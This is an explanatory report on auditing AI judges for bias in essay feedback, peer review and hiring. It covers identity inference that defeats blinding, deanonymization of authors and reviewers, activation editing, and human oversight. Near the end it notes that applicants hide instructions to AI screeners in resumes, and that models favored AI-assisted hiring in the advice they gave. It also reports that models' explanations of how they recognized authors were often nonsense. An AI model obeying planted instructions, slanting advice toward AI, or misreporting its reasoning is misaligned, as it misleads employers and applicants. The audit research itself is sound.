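A mathematics answer can also contain clues about a student's family. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?* had eight models grade two versions of the same work 30 times each. One version mentioned Whole Foods and violin recitals, and the other mentioned Dollar General and a pickup truck. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the Whole Foods version about ten percentage points higher and GPT-4 Turbo about two, while the other six models showed no significant difference. Several models gave full marks despite the errors, so they could not have shown a bias. In the printed example, the wealthier student's answer is $23.03 and the poorer student's is $23.0. If the versions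 the models graded also differed this way, that could have caused some of the gap. The models graded only one piece of work, so the results don't show how they treat other students' work.

### Different comments on the same essay

Auditing only the scores would miss bias in written feedback. Two students could both get a 4 while one receives advice on evidence and the other on spelling. After a year of such comments, they might write very differently.

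In *Marked Pedagogies*, a study at Stanford University, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) told GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models to comment on 600 essays by eighth graders in the role of a middle school English teacher. They repeated each request with one added sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American," and compared how often each word appeared in the comments.

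| Description of the student | Compared with | More common words | Less common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | great, powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic | White | cultural, family, English, vocabulary | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Female | Male | love, empathy, feel | explain, specific, data |
| English learner | No description | spelling, verb, tense | evidence, argument, reasoning |
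| Learning disability | No description | easier, shorter, simpler | analysis, reasoning, argument |

Given identical essays, the models offered more praise and fewer corrections when the student was presented as Black, and more comments on the student's English when the student was presented as Hispanic.

To measure these shifts, Tan and colleagues took the 20 words most typical of feedback for each group and calculated their share of all the words in the comments, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topic. The words typical of feedback to Black students made up 1.0% of the total when the prompt didn't describe the student, about 2.9% when it called the student Black and about 1.4% when it called the student white. These increases may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose and counted the words in the same comments. An auditor could avoid this by using half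 of the essays to choose the words and the other half to count them.

Teachers rarely type a student's race into a prompt, and when Tan and colleagues used names instead of descriptions, the shifts were smaller and less consistent. But school software often stores students' language status, disabilities and past grades, and a connected feedback tool could pass these to the model. Tan told The Hechinger Report that even without such descriptions, the models' comments were rather discouraging and focused on corrections.

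Word counts don't measure whether a comment is useful. Some English learners may benefit from more help with verbs, and many educators want feedback to acknowledge a student's background. The study used only two essay topics, and nobody measured how students' writing changed afterward. The main concern is that praise or grammar advice replaced comments on evidence and reasoning, which students also need. Tanya Baker, who directs the National Writing Project, worried that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better.

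Teachers do something similar. According to research that Tan and colleagues cite, teachers, especially white ones, tend to give minority students more praise and less criticism, partly for fear of seeming racist. The models may have learned this from human writing. But no teachers commented on these 600 essays, so the study can't show whether the models were more or less biased than teachers.

Schools can also run a paired test on comments. Teachers who can't see the names or descriptions sort the comments into categories such as praise, grammar, evidence and reasoning. If one group gets fewer comments on reasoning for the same essays, the tool gives that group less help with reasoning, even if the scores are identical.

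## Whether hiding identity works when a model can infer it

Most of these audits changed a name, a university or a description that the model could read, so the obvious remedy is to delete it. But the model still has the rest of the text, and it has learned from far more writing than any reviewer could read. It may be able to work out who wrote a paper, or that a student grew up speaking another language. Whether this identity inference defeats blinding depends on three questions:

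1. Does the text contain clues to the author's identity or group?
2. Can the model use those clues?
3. Does what the model infers change the score?

Blinding fails to protect against bias only if the answer to all three questions is yes. Recognizing authors does no harm if the judge treats them all alike, and a judge that would favor famous authors can't do so if it never recognizes them. Only the third question is about bias, but most research has addressed the first two.

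A judge may also have the separate problem of taking marks off for dialect words, whoever wrote them. Removing names doesn't prevent this, because the penalty doesn't depend on inferring anything about the writer.

### How often human reviewers recognize authors

In 2016, three conferences on software and programming languages asked reviewers of anonymous papers to name an author if they thought they knew one. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) analyzed the 2,819 reviews.

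| | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a correct guess | 10% | 26% | 19% |
| Correct guesses, as a share of reviews with any guess | 72% | 85% | 74% |
| Papers with at least one correct guess | 25% | 50% | 44% |
| Acceptance rate when nobody guessed | 21% | 21% | 7% |
| Acceptance rate after a correct guess | 22% | 32% | 22% |
| Acceptance rate after only wrong guesses | 23% | 25% | 25% |

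Between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. But every paper had at least three reviewers, so for a quarter to a half of the papers, at least one reviewer identified an author. Some reviewers may also have recognized an author and not said so. Self-described experts guessed more often than other reviewers but were generally no more accurate. At ASE, the most common basis for a guess was the paper's topic, followed by references to earlier work, data or code, and then having read a draft. A few papers were much easier to identify than the rest. At PLDI, 13% of the papers attracted 40% of the guesses.

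PLDI accepted 22% of the papers whose authors a reviewer had identified, but only 7% of those whose authors no reviewer had tried to guess. Papers with only wrong guesses did just as well as the first group, so the gap may not be a bonus for known authors. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers tend to attribute good work to researchers they know, in which case the quality of the paper prompted the guess. Alternatively, reviewers may favor a paper because they wrongly credit it to a famous researcher. The acceptance rates can't separate these explanations, and studies of models have the same difficulty.

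### What models can recognize

Research papers can contain enough clues to identify an author. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) trained a model on papers by 2,070 researchers, with about 100 papers for each. It named an author of 73.4% of the papers it had not seen, while a random guess would be right about once in 2,000 tries. The test was easier than real reviewing, because every paper had an author on the list and the model could learn from papers written after the one it was tested on. The result is little evidence of whether a general-purpose model could do the same.

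*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested whether two general models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, could identify a paper's last author from five names. The models saw only the names and the paper's title and abstract. The other four names were usually those of researchers on similar topics. All the papers appeared after the models' training data ended in 2023. For comparison, 20 graduate researchers each judged five papers. The table shows how often the true author was among the top choices.

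| | First choice | Top two | Top three | Top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42% | 62% | 76% | 88% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| People | 11% | 23% | 41% | 61% |

Gloire and Mitra describe the model's 42% as a nearly fourfold improvement on the human figure of 11%. But the human figure is a doubtful baseline, because it is well below the 20% expected from random guessing. People also put the true author last 39% of the time, about twice as often as chance would. Participants who knew nothing about the authors should have matched chance, so something in the test or the scoring probably lowered the true author's rank. For example, participants gave each name a confidence score, and ties may have counted as misses. It is safer to compare the model with chance, and its score was about twice that.

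The models relied heavily on topic. Qwen's accuracy rose to 69% when the other four names came from a random pool of researchers, and Llama's fell from 40% to 37% when a different database supplied candidates whose work was closer in topic. An LLM judge also doesn't normally receive a list of five possible authors. In early trials that let the models name anyone, the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyze.

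Two other studies concern the anonymity of reviewers, not authors. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) used a model to search 147,367 anonymous ICLR reviews for ones by the same person. Nine volunteers checked the results for their own reviews. In 7 of 25 test cases (28%), the model's top five included another review by the same reviewer, compared with 0.03% for random guessing. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 12% to 49%.

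The second study, by Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, matched 298 reviews to papers by the same reviewers, typically from 414 candidates per review. The right paper came first 35% of the time when GPT-6 Luna made the final ranking and 56% when the stronger GPT-6 Astra did. Both studies show that models can connect anonymous texts by the same person, and Wang and Luo's results suggest that this ability is improving. Neither study shows that a judge can recognize the author of a paper it is scoring.

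### Well-known and unknown writers

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave several models passages she had never published and asked who had written them (*I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, The Argument). Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a draft column. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. ChatGPT named her from only two of the five.

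Other writers repeated the test. According to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), the columnist Megan McArdle found that Claude could identify her from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel, and from even less of a eulogy for her mother. A much less prominent writer reports in *claude knows who you are* that Claude reliably named him too. But a commenter on that post succeeded in only four of eight attempts, and thought those successes came from the subject matter, not the style. One of Piper's readers first got the names of other writers because the reader's own settings listed them, but got Piper's name every time after deleting the list.

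The model failed on passages by Piper's friends who had published little under their own names. For one of them, it instead named two of that person's friends, including Piper. A model judging work could likewise credit a newcomer's writing to a better-known person who writes similarly. Piper also found that the models' explanations for their correct answers were often nonsense, so an auditor can't rely on a model's explanation of how it recognized someone.

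These are anecdotes from people who chose to take part, and nobody counted the failures systematically. But the anecdotes suggest that recognition depends on how much someone has published. If so, blinding would hide newcomers better than established authors, and a judge biased toward famous authors could still favor some of them. Gloire and Mitra found almost no difference between senior and junior authors, but their models had a list of names, so they only had to match a topic to a person, not recall a name.

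Hiding authors' names can reduce bias even if the judge can sometimes infer them. Suppose a judge adds 0.6 points when it knows an author is famous, and recognizes 30% of famous authors' papers without their names. Hiding the names then reduces famous authors' average advantage from 0.6 points to 0.18.

### Memorized papers and web search

A model doesn't have to infer who wrote a paper if it was trained on a copy with the names on it. Many researchers post their papers online before a conference reviews them, and those copies may end up in training data. Gloire and Mitra removed papers that matched earlier versions on arXiv, a public site for research papers. They then searched the web for 200 of the remaining papers and found that they had missed an earlier version of one.

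A conference can avoid memorized papers by using a model whose training data ended before authors could have posted their submissions, as Alharbi did. But this rules out the newest models, and it won't work for a paper that has been online for a year while its authors submitted it to one conference after another.

Web search creates the same problem for any model. AAAI's review system searched the web for related work, and such a search can turn up the paper itself. Some human reviewers at the 2016 conferences found the authors' code or project websites this way. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) gave models with web access 338 online profiles without names, and the models correctly identified 67% of the people. Those people had linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than most. The models also identified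 an estimated 9 of 33 scientists from redacted interviews about their research. Turning off search would prevent this but would make the judge worse at checking whether an idea is new.

Clues can also come from outside the text, like the filenames in Popov's experiment. An institution should give each file a neutral name and delete its document properties before giving it to a model.

### Does the inference change the score?

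Students and most job applicants have published little, so a model is unlikely to know their names, but it may still infer which group they belong to. The most direct evidence on whether this affects scores comes from school essays.

In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) of Cambium, the company that scores New Jersey's tests, trained an older language model, XLNet, to score essays. They then tried to predict each student's group from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes from an essay before it produces a score. The predictions were weak on nearly every topic, with a kappa of 0.4 or less. The exception was a topic about distance learning, where the hidden states distinguished English learners from other students with a kappa of 0.75.

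So the scorer's hidden states sometimes contained information about a student's background, but Kwako and Ormerod say they can't tell whether the scorer used it in the scores. Their figures give some reason to doubt that it did. On the distance-learning topic, the scorer put English learners 0.28 standard deviations below other students with the same human score. On three topics where the hidden states contained much less information about language, the gap was 0.31 to 0.37. If the scorer were using the information, the gap would probably be largest where the information was clearest. None of these gaps was statistically significant on its own, so this evidence is weak.

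A year later, Yang, Raković and colleagues tested GPT-4o in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, using 5,592 essays on six topics from the same collection. In separate sessions, they asked it to guess each student's gender, to guess whether the student was a native English speaker, and to score the essay. It declined to guess gender for about 92% of students but nearly always guessed language background. Its language guesses were right 82% of the time on average.

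Answering "native" every time would have been right more often than that 82%, because about 92% of the students on an average topic were native speakers. GPT-4o beat this rule only on distance learning, where a quarter of the students were non-native and GPT-4o classified about 86% of all students correctly. XLNet's hidden states had also been most revealing on that topic.

Yang and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's scores with human ones. Among students whose background GPT-4o had guessed correctly, its errors were 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. Among the other students, its errors were 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers. In a regression, the overall pattern was the same and was significant on three of the six topics, but on a fourth the effect was significant in the opposite direction. Larger errors can also mean scores that were too high, so the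 result doesn't by itself show a penalty for non-native writers.

We would expect this pattern if GPT-4o recognized non-native writers and then scored them differently, but it could also appear if the scores didn't depend on any inference about the writer. Suppose 100 non-native students write essays, and 60 of the essays are missing many articles ("a" and "the"). The judge takes one point off every essay with this fault, whoever wrote it. When asked separately to guess the students' backgrounds, the judge labels 54 of those 60 students as non-native, but only 8 of the other 40.

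| Non-native students | Number | Essays with many missing articles | Average points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified correctly | 62 | 54 | 0.87 |
| Not identified | 38 | 6 | 0.16 |

The students whom the model identified lost far more points, yet the judge never used their background. The missing articles caused both the low scores and the correct guesses. Gayed suggests that the model may similarly have reacted to sentence structure or errors typical of a writer's first language in the TOEFL essays. If the rubric doesn't count those features, the penalty is unfair, but hiding the writer's background would not remove it.

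GPT-4o also guessed and scored in separate sessions, so its stated guess could not have influenced the score. The experiment shows what the model can infer when asked, which may differ from what it infers while scoring.

### A test that could settle the question

A better test would keep the text the same and change only the name attached to it. The auditor would use work that the model can't have seen and prepare three versions of each piece: one with no name, one with the true author's name, and one with the name of another author in the same field. In a separate conversation, the auditor would ask the model who wrote the version with no name.

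The table shows how four imaginary judges would score a paper by a famous author whom the model can recognize from the text.

| Judge | No name | True, famous name | False, unknown name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ignores identity | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2. Rewards fame, but only when it sees the name | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 3. Rewards fame, and infers the author when there is no name | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
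| 4. Penalizes unknown names, but only when it sees them | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 |

Blinding works for Judges 2 and 4 and fails for Judge 3. An auditor who compared only the blinded and true-name versions would find no difference for Judge 3 and might conclude that names don't affect its judgments. The false-name version reveals the bias, provided that the judge treats the name as real.

Judges 3 and 4 still look alike, because both score the paper 0.6 points lower under the unknown name than in the other two versions. The separate measure of inference distinguishes them. On papers that the model can't recognize, Judge 3 behaves like Judge 2 and gives 0.6 points more when it sees the famous name, while Judge 4 behaves as before. The auditor can therefore calculate how much of the name's effect gets past the blinding:

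leakage = (true-name score − blinded score) for unrecognized papers − (true-name score − blinded score) for recognized papers

Leakage is 0.6 for Judge 3 and zero for the others.

The authors a model recognizes will often be more famous than those it doesn't, so seeing their names may affect its scores more. The auditor can correct for this in the false-name versions by also putting the recognized authors' names on other people's papers. If an author's name adds half a point to someone else's paper but nothing to the author's own, the model probably recognized the author without it. The false names must be believable, because a physicist's name on a psychology paper could change the score for other reasons.

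The auditor should ask about the author in more than one way, because a model may decline to name anyone even when it could make a good guess. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, declined 9% of the comparisons in Wang and Luo's study. The auditor can offer a list of candidates and ask about the author's country, seniority and type of university, since these might affect a model's judgment even if it can't name the author. For student essays, descriptions such as "native speaker" and "non-native speaker" can replace the names.

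Because this test compares two differences, it needs about four times as many papers to measure the leakage as precisely as an ordinary paired test measures a name effect, even if the model recognizes half of the authors. A large conference is well placed to run it, with the authors' permission, because it knows who wrote each submission and many submissions have never been online.

Alharbi's study had part of this design, because it included versions with no author. Each model's average score for those was within 0.05 points of its averages for the versions with prestigious and obscure authors. But the study didn't measure inference separately, so it can't show whether either model recognized authors in the blinded versions.

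### Removing more than the name

An institution could also remove some of the remaining clues, but every method of doing so removes content too. This table shows how well three methods worked in different studies. The measures differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Material and measure | Change to the text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers, correct author out of 2,070 | Remove the reference list | 73.4% | 70.0% |
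| Reference lists alone, correct author out of 2,070 | Remove self-citations | 54.3% | 43.3% |
| Anonymous reviews, reviewer's own paper in the top ten | Light AI rewriting | 63.4% | 56.7% |
| Anonymous reviews, reviewer's own paper in the top ten | Heavy AI rewriting | 63.4% | 49.7% |
| News articles, accuracy score from 0 to 1 | Plain AI paraphrase | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| News articles, accuracy score from 0 to 1 | AI rewriting aimed at the author's habits | 0.83 | 0.56 |

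Removing the whole reference list does little to hide who wrote a paper, and it stops a judge from checking whether the paper credits earlier work or describes it correctly. Bauersfeld and colleagues found that their model lost only 3.4 percentage points of accuracy at identifying authors without the list, because the text alone contained most of the same information. Authors can instead keep the list and cite their own papers as if someone else had written them.

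Having a model rewrite every submission in the same style is also a form of blinding, since style can reveal who wrote something. Wang and Luo measured how many bits of information a review's style and content each gave about the reviewer. (One bit is enough to halve a list of equally likely candidates.) Heavy rewriting cut the style information from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, but the content information fell only from 1.12 to 1.09. Reviewers remained identifiable mainly because of what they knew and wrote about.

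Targeted rewriting worked better on news articles. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, a different Zhang and Zhang (2026) had a model decide whether a given journalist had written an article. After rewriting that targeted the journalist's writing habits, the model did little better than guessing. Journalists often cover the same events, so style may matter more for identifying them than for identifying researchers, whose topics identify them.

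Both studies checked that the rewriting had preserved the meaning, but only with software that measures overall similarity. Wang and Luo's rewritten reviews had similarity scores above 0.99 out of 1. So did the hedged papers in *Style over Substance?*, yet models still rated those papers lower than the originals. A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a rewritten paper will get the same verdict. Before relying on rewriting, an institution should have experts compare a sample of the originals with the new versions, and it should check that the judge still notices planted errors.

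The rewriting model also sees the original text, so it could improve some groups' work more than others'. In hiring, however, rewriting every resume with the same model might also reduce the advantage that applicants who already use that model have over people who write their own.

The most drastic option is to have one model list a paper's claims, methods and results, and another judge only the list. This removes nearly all the author's style but leaves the topic. When Wang and Luo matched reviews to papers by content alone, the right paper was in the top ten 59.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% when they also used style. The judge would also lose the details it needs to check a proof or detect contradictions between the text and a table. If the first model changed "may improve" to "improves", the judge would be assessing a claim the author never made.

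Extraction suits hiring better, because an employer can ask every applicant for the same facts, such as licenses, skills and years of experience. But these facts may include an employment gap, which could count fully against applicants for whom recruiters would otherwise have made allowances, as in the French experiment. In schools, a list of a student's arguments could support a separate mark for ideas, but it wouldn't show how well the student writes.

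## What to change after an audit

If an audit finds bias, US employers can change the judge's instructions, the model, or the way they combine its verdicts, or they can leave the decision to people. Removing names won't fix a judge that infers an applicant's group from the rest of the file, and federal law bars employers from adding points to one group's scores.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

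The easiest change is to add an instruction to the prompt. Karvonen and Marks tested four. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another was a warning against both favoring and penalizing historically disadvantaged groups. The third was an instruction to look for hidden assumptions in the model's own assessment, and the longest was an explanation of the principles of fair hiring in several paragraphs.

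In a basic test, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero with these instructions. The instructions did not prevent gaps once the prompt included realistic company details, and the gap reached 15 percentage points for some combinations of model, company and instruction. Every prompt contained one of the four instructions, so the study can't show whether they reduced the gaps.

Instructions also failed in grading, where models told to ignore language errors still took marks off for them. An instruction is easy to try, but an institution should rely on it only after repeating the audit with the full prompt it uses in practice.

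### Editing the model's internal numbers

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the model from using race and gender at all. As a model reads a resume, each of its layers represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called an activation. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and many concepts correspond to a direction in that space. The method finds the directions for race and gender and removes the differences along them:

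1. Run the model on invented scenarios that differ in a person's race or gender, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. Divide each number by its usual spread, so that naturally large numbers don't dominate, and scale the result to a length of one. This gives the direction, u.
3. Find each group's average position along u, and take the midpoint between the two, b.
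4. When the model reads a real resume, move every activation to that midpoint.

The last step uses this formula, where v is the original activation and v · u is its position along the direction:

edited activation = v − (v · u − b) × u

If activations for white candidates average 3 along the race direction and those for Black candidates average 1, the midpoint is 2. The edit moves an activation at 2.8 down to 2 and one at 1.1 up to 2, without changing anything at right angles to that direction.

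Mistral Small had favored Black candidates by 11 points when the prompt included details about Meta. After the edit, the gaps in all four open models were usually under one point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group, although the researchers had found the directions using more obvious clues. It can therefore reduce a bias that blinding would miss.

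The table shows two possible side effects. The knowledge test is MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions. The acceptance rates come from the realistic hiring prompts.

| Model | Knowledge test before | Knowledge test after | Candidates accepted before | Candidates accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
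| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. If two groups are the same size, closing a 10-point gap by raising the lower one lifts the average by only five points. This model's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably made it more lenient in general. An employer would need to set a new cutoff and check that the edited model still scores weaker resumes lower, which a general knowledge test doesn't measure.

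Only the model's developer, or someone using an open model, can make this edit. The study covered only two contrasts, Black versus white and male versus female. A similar earlier method roughly halved racial bias but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

### Averaging verdicts and changing the format

Averaging several ratings reduces noise but not bias. In the Texas teaching study, a model's ratings of the same application varied by around half a point. The average of four independent ratings would vary by about a quarter of a point. But if a name lowers an applicant's rating by 0.1 points, it will lower the average by the same amount, however many ratings the employer uses.

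Averaging can even make that penalty do more harm. Suppose applicants' true scores also have a standard deviation of half a point, and the employer interviews half of the unpenalized applicants. With one rating each, 44% of the penalized group get an interview. With the average of many ratings, only 42% do, because averaging narrows the spread of scores.

Averaging over different orders of candidates removes the advantage of being listed first, provided that everyone appears equally often in each position. Averaging over different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If k models have equally large errors, and r is the correlation between any two models' errors, then:

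error of the average = error of one model × √[r + (1 − r) ÷ k]

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the verdicts of five models reduces the error by about 23%, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it by only 29%. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the models share. Whenever the models that Karvonen and Marks tested were biased, they favored Black and female candidates, so averaging their verdicts would not have canceled the bias.

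If the audit shows that the judge barely responds to quality, changing the verdict format may help more. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed required qualifications from resumes for 14 jobs and asked four models for verdicts in several formats. The table shows the share of jobs in which the model's average verdict fell.

| Model | One qualification removed, yes or no | One removed, numerical score | Three removed, yes or no | Three removed, numerical score |
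|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 86% | 36% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 79% | 86% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 79% | 14% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 100% | 79% | 100% |

Some of the difference between scores and yes-or-no answers is unavoidable, since a yes-or-no answer changes only when a resume crosses the model's cutoff. Even so, in 12 of the 14 jobs, Nemotron shortlisted the resume just as often after it lost all three required qualifications. Asking for scores lets the employer choose the cutoff. Roy and colleagues found little or no name-related bias in any of the four models, but an employer who changes the format should still repeat the name test.

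### Letting the model comment but not score

An institution can also limit the model to comments and let people decide the score. ICLR tried this in late 2024 with a system that gave reviewers feedback on their reviews of papers submitted to its 2025 meeting. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system suggested ways to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed out questions that the submission already answered and flagged rude remarks. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, and the system had no access to their scores.

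Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for this feedback. Of the reviewers who received it, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But those 100 all came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions.

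The feedback had no significant effect on average score changes. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others. Chance could explain this gap, though a true effect of about three percentage points is also possible. The trial didn't test whether the feedback affected some groups of authors more than others.

The randomized trial at ICML 2026 compared the conference's two policies on LLM use. Kim and colleagues took the papers whose authors allowed LLM use and moved a random tenth of them, 1,686 papers, to the policy that banned it. The conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest. The researchers also randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to one of the policies and compared their scores on the same 940 papers. The average difference was 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with an interval from −0.067 to 0.071.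 Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer under the permissive policy.

This is strong evidence that the choice of policy hardly affected scores, but much weaker evidence about the effect of using an LLM. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, the Pangram detector classed 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. If the policy changed how only 13% of reviews were written, and LLM use raised those scores by half a point, the average would rise by 0.065 points, which is within the interval. The trial also compared average scores for all papers, so it could not detect a bias for or against particular authors.

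For each paper in its 2026 experiment, NeurIPS randomly assigns a participating reviewer to work without help, with open-ended access to an LLM, or with more structured guidance. The organizers log every exchange with the model to record how reviewers use it, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which kind of help the reviewer had. The design lets the organizers compare the same reviewer's work with and without the tool. However, reviewers could use another model when they are supposed to work alone, and the experiment includes only reviewers and authors who agreed to take part.

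### Can human reviewers correct a biased model?

Employers can keep the model's recommendations and have a person make the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, using data from 528 people recruited online to choose candidates for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five resumes and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and the fifth was unqualified. Participants who rejected the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

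The first round had no AI. In later rounds, participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI with a chosen level of bias. These are the results for the high-paid jobs:

| AI recommendations | Share favoring white candidates | Chance that a participant picked two white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
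| Moderate bias toward the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand seemed to shift some choices by about 13 points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

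Because the candidates were equally qualified, the experiment can't show whether participants would have rejected a clearly better candidate on the AI's advice. But a small bias matters most in close decisions. A shortlist with two white candidates and one Black candidate looks normal by itself, so the person checking it would notice the bias only by counting the choices across many shortlists.

Professionals didn't reliably correct bias either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some had help from an AI that favored men and Germans, and others from one that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned them that relying on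 the biased one could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair and biased AIs equally, though only loosely. They favored women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favored men with the biased one. The fair AI didn't reduce nationality bias. Both AIs were simple prediction models, not LLMs, but the result suggests that a warning is not enough.

Real recruiters did better at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each job, its software recommends 100 candidates, and recruiters can use or skip the list before searching the database themselves. They can't see candidates' names, photos or gender. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared the selection rates of women and men across 58,765 jobs.

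| Who chose the candidates | Women's selection rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and could then search | 0.85 |

Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry or the difficulty of the job, so differences between jobs might explain why 0.85 is higher than 0.81. The ratios also cover everyone in the database, whatever their occupation, so a figure below 1 doesn't prove bias.

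The result was probably better because these recruiters could look beyond the list. When they used the list, the ratio was 0.79 for candidates they took from it and 0.88 for those they found afterward. Someone who can only approve or reject the model's choices can't help the people it left out. Human review may therefore help or do nothing, depending on how the employer organizes it, so an audit should test the final decisions as well as the recommendations.

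### When to repeat the audit

An audit applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. Roy and colleagues treat the prompt, the decision format and the screening rules as part of that system, along with the model. These rules follow from the evidence:

- **After any change:** Rerun the saved pairs before using a new model, prompt, cutoff or input format. A new company description or a stricter limit on interviews also counts as a change.
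- **On a schedule:** Repeat the audit even if nobody has changed the system. At Jobindex, the women-to-men ratio for the software's top recommendations rose by about 0.002 a month over 27 months, although nobody retrained the model. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the mix of people in the database had changed.
- **On live applications:** Each month, rerun a random sample of recent applications under different names, without affecting the applicants. Compare each group's selection rate before and after human review, and count how often reviewers overrule the model for each group.
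- **Against a human baseline:** Send a small random share of applications to people who don't see the model's verdict. ICML assigned some reviewers' policies at random partly to monitor differences in scores, and promised to compensate for any systematic ones.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. If a fair judge has a 5% chance of failing each monthly test, it has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. After a single failed test, the institution should therefore run a larger one before changing anything.

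### What a published audit should disclose

An audit report should give enough detail for a reader to answer the questions in the earlier checklist. If the institution changed the system after the audit, the report should also include:

- the gap before and after the change, measured on files that nobody used to develop the fix
- every fix tried, including those that failed
- whether the changed judge still gives lower scores to files with planted errors
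- the gap in final decisions after human review
- who paid for the audit, and whether the vendor could edit or delay the report
- the date of the next audit and the changes that would trigger an earlier one.

Vendors have a fair reason to keep their exact prompts secret, because some applicants hide instructions to AI screeners in their resumes. A vendor can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the prompt that changes whenever the prompt does. The auditor can confirm that the code matches the audited prompt, and customers can then ask whether that prompt is still in use.

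### A worked decision

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications a year, half from group A and half from group B, and its recruiters interview about 20% of applicants. The employer is considering replacing the recruiters with an open model. In a paired test on 4,000 files, names typical of group B lower the model's selection rate by two percentage points, and the model's decision differs between the two versions of a file in 5% of pairs.

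The employer also tests its recruiters. It gives each of 1,200 old applications to two recruiters, under a different name for each recruiter. The gap is three points, and 20% of pairs are discordant because recruiters often disagree. Finally, the employer edits the race direction out of the model and repeats the first test.

| Process | Gap in points | 95% interval | Interviews group B loses each year |
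|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 3.0 | 0.5 to 5.5 | 150 |
| Original model | 2.0 | 1.3 to 2.7 | 100 |
| Edited model | 0.3 | −0.4 to 1.0 | 15 |

Group B seems to lose 50 fewer interviews a year with the original model than with recruiters, but the employer can't be confident of that. The interval for the difference runs from 1.6 points in the recruiters' favor to 3.6 points in the model's. Reliably detecting a one-point difference would take more than 15,000 recruiter pairs, which is more than a year's applications.

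The original model would also pass the four-fifths rule if the two groups' files were equally good, because selection rates of 20% and 18% give an impact ratio of 0.9. Passing doesn't justify accepting it when a better version is available. The employer also shouldn't ask a language model for advice, because *BiasLab* (2026) found that models uniformly preferred AI-assisted hiring.

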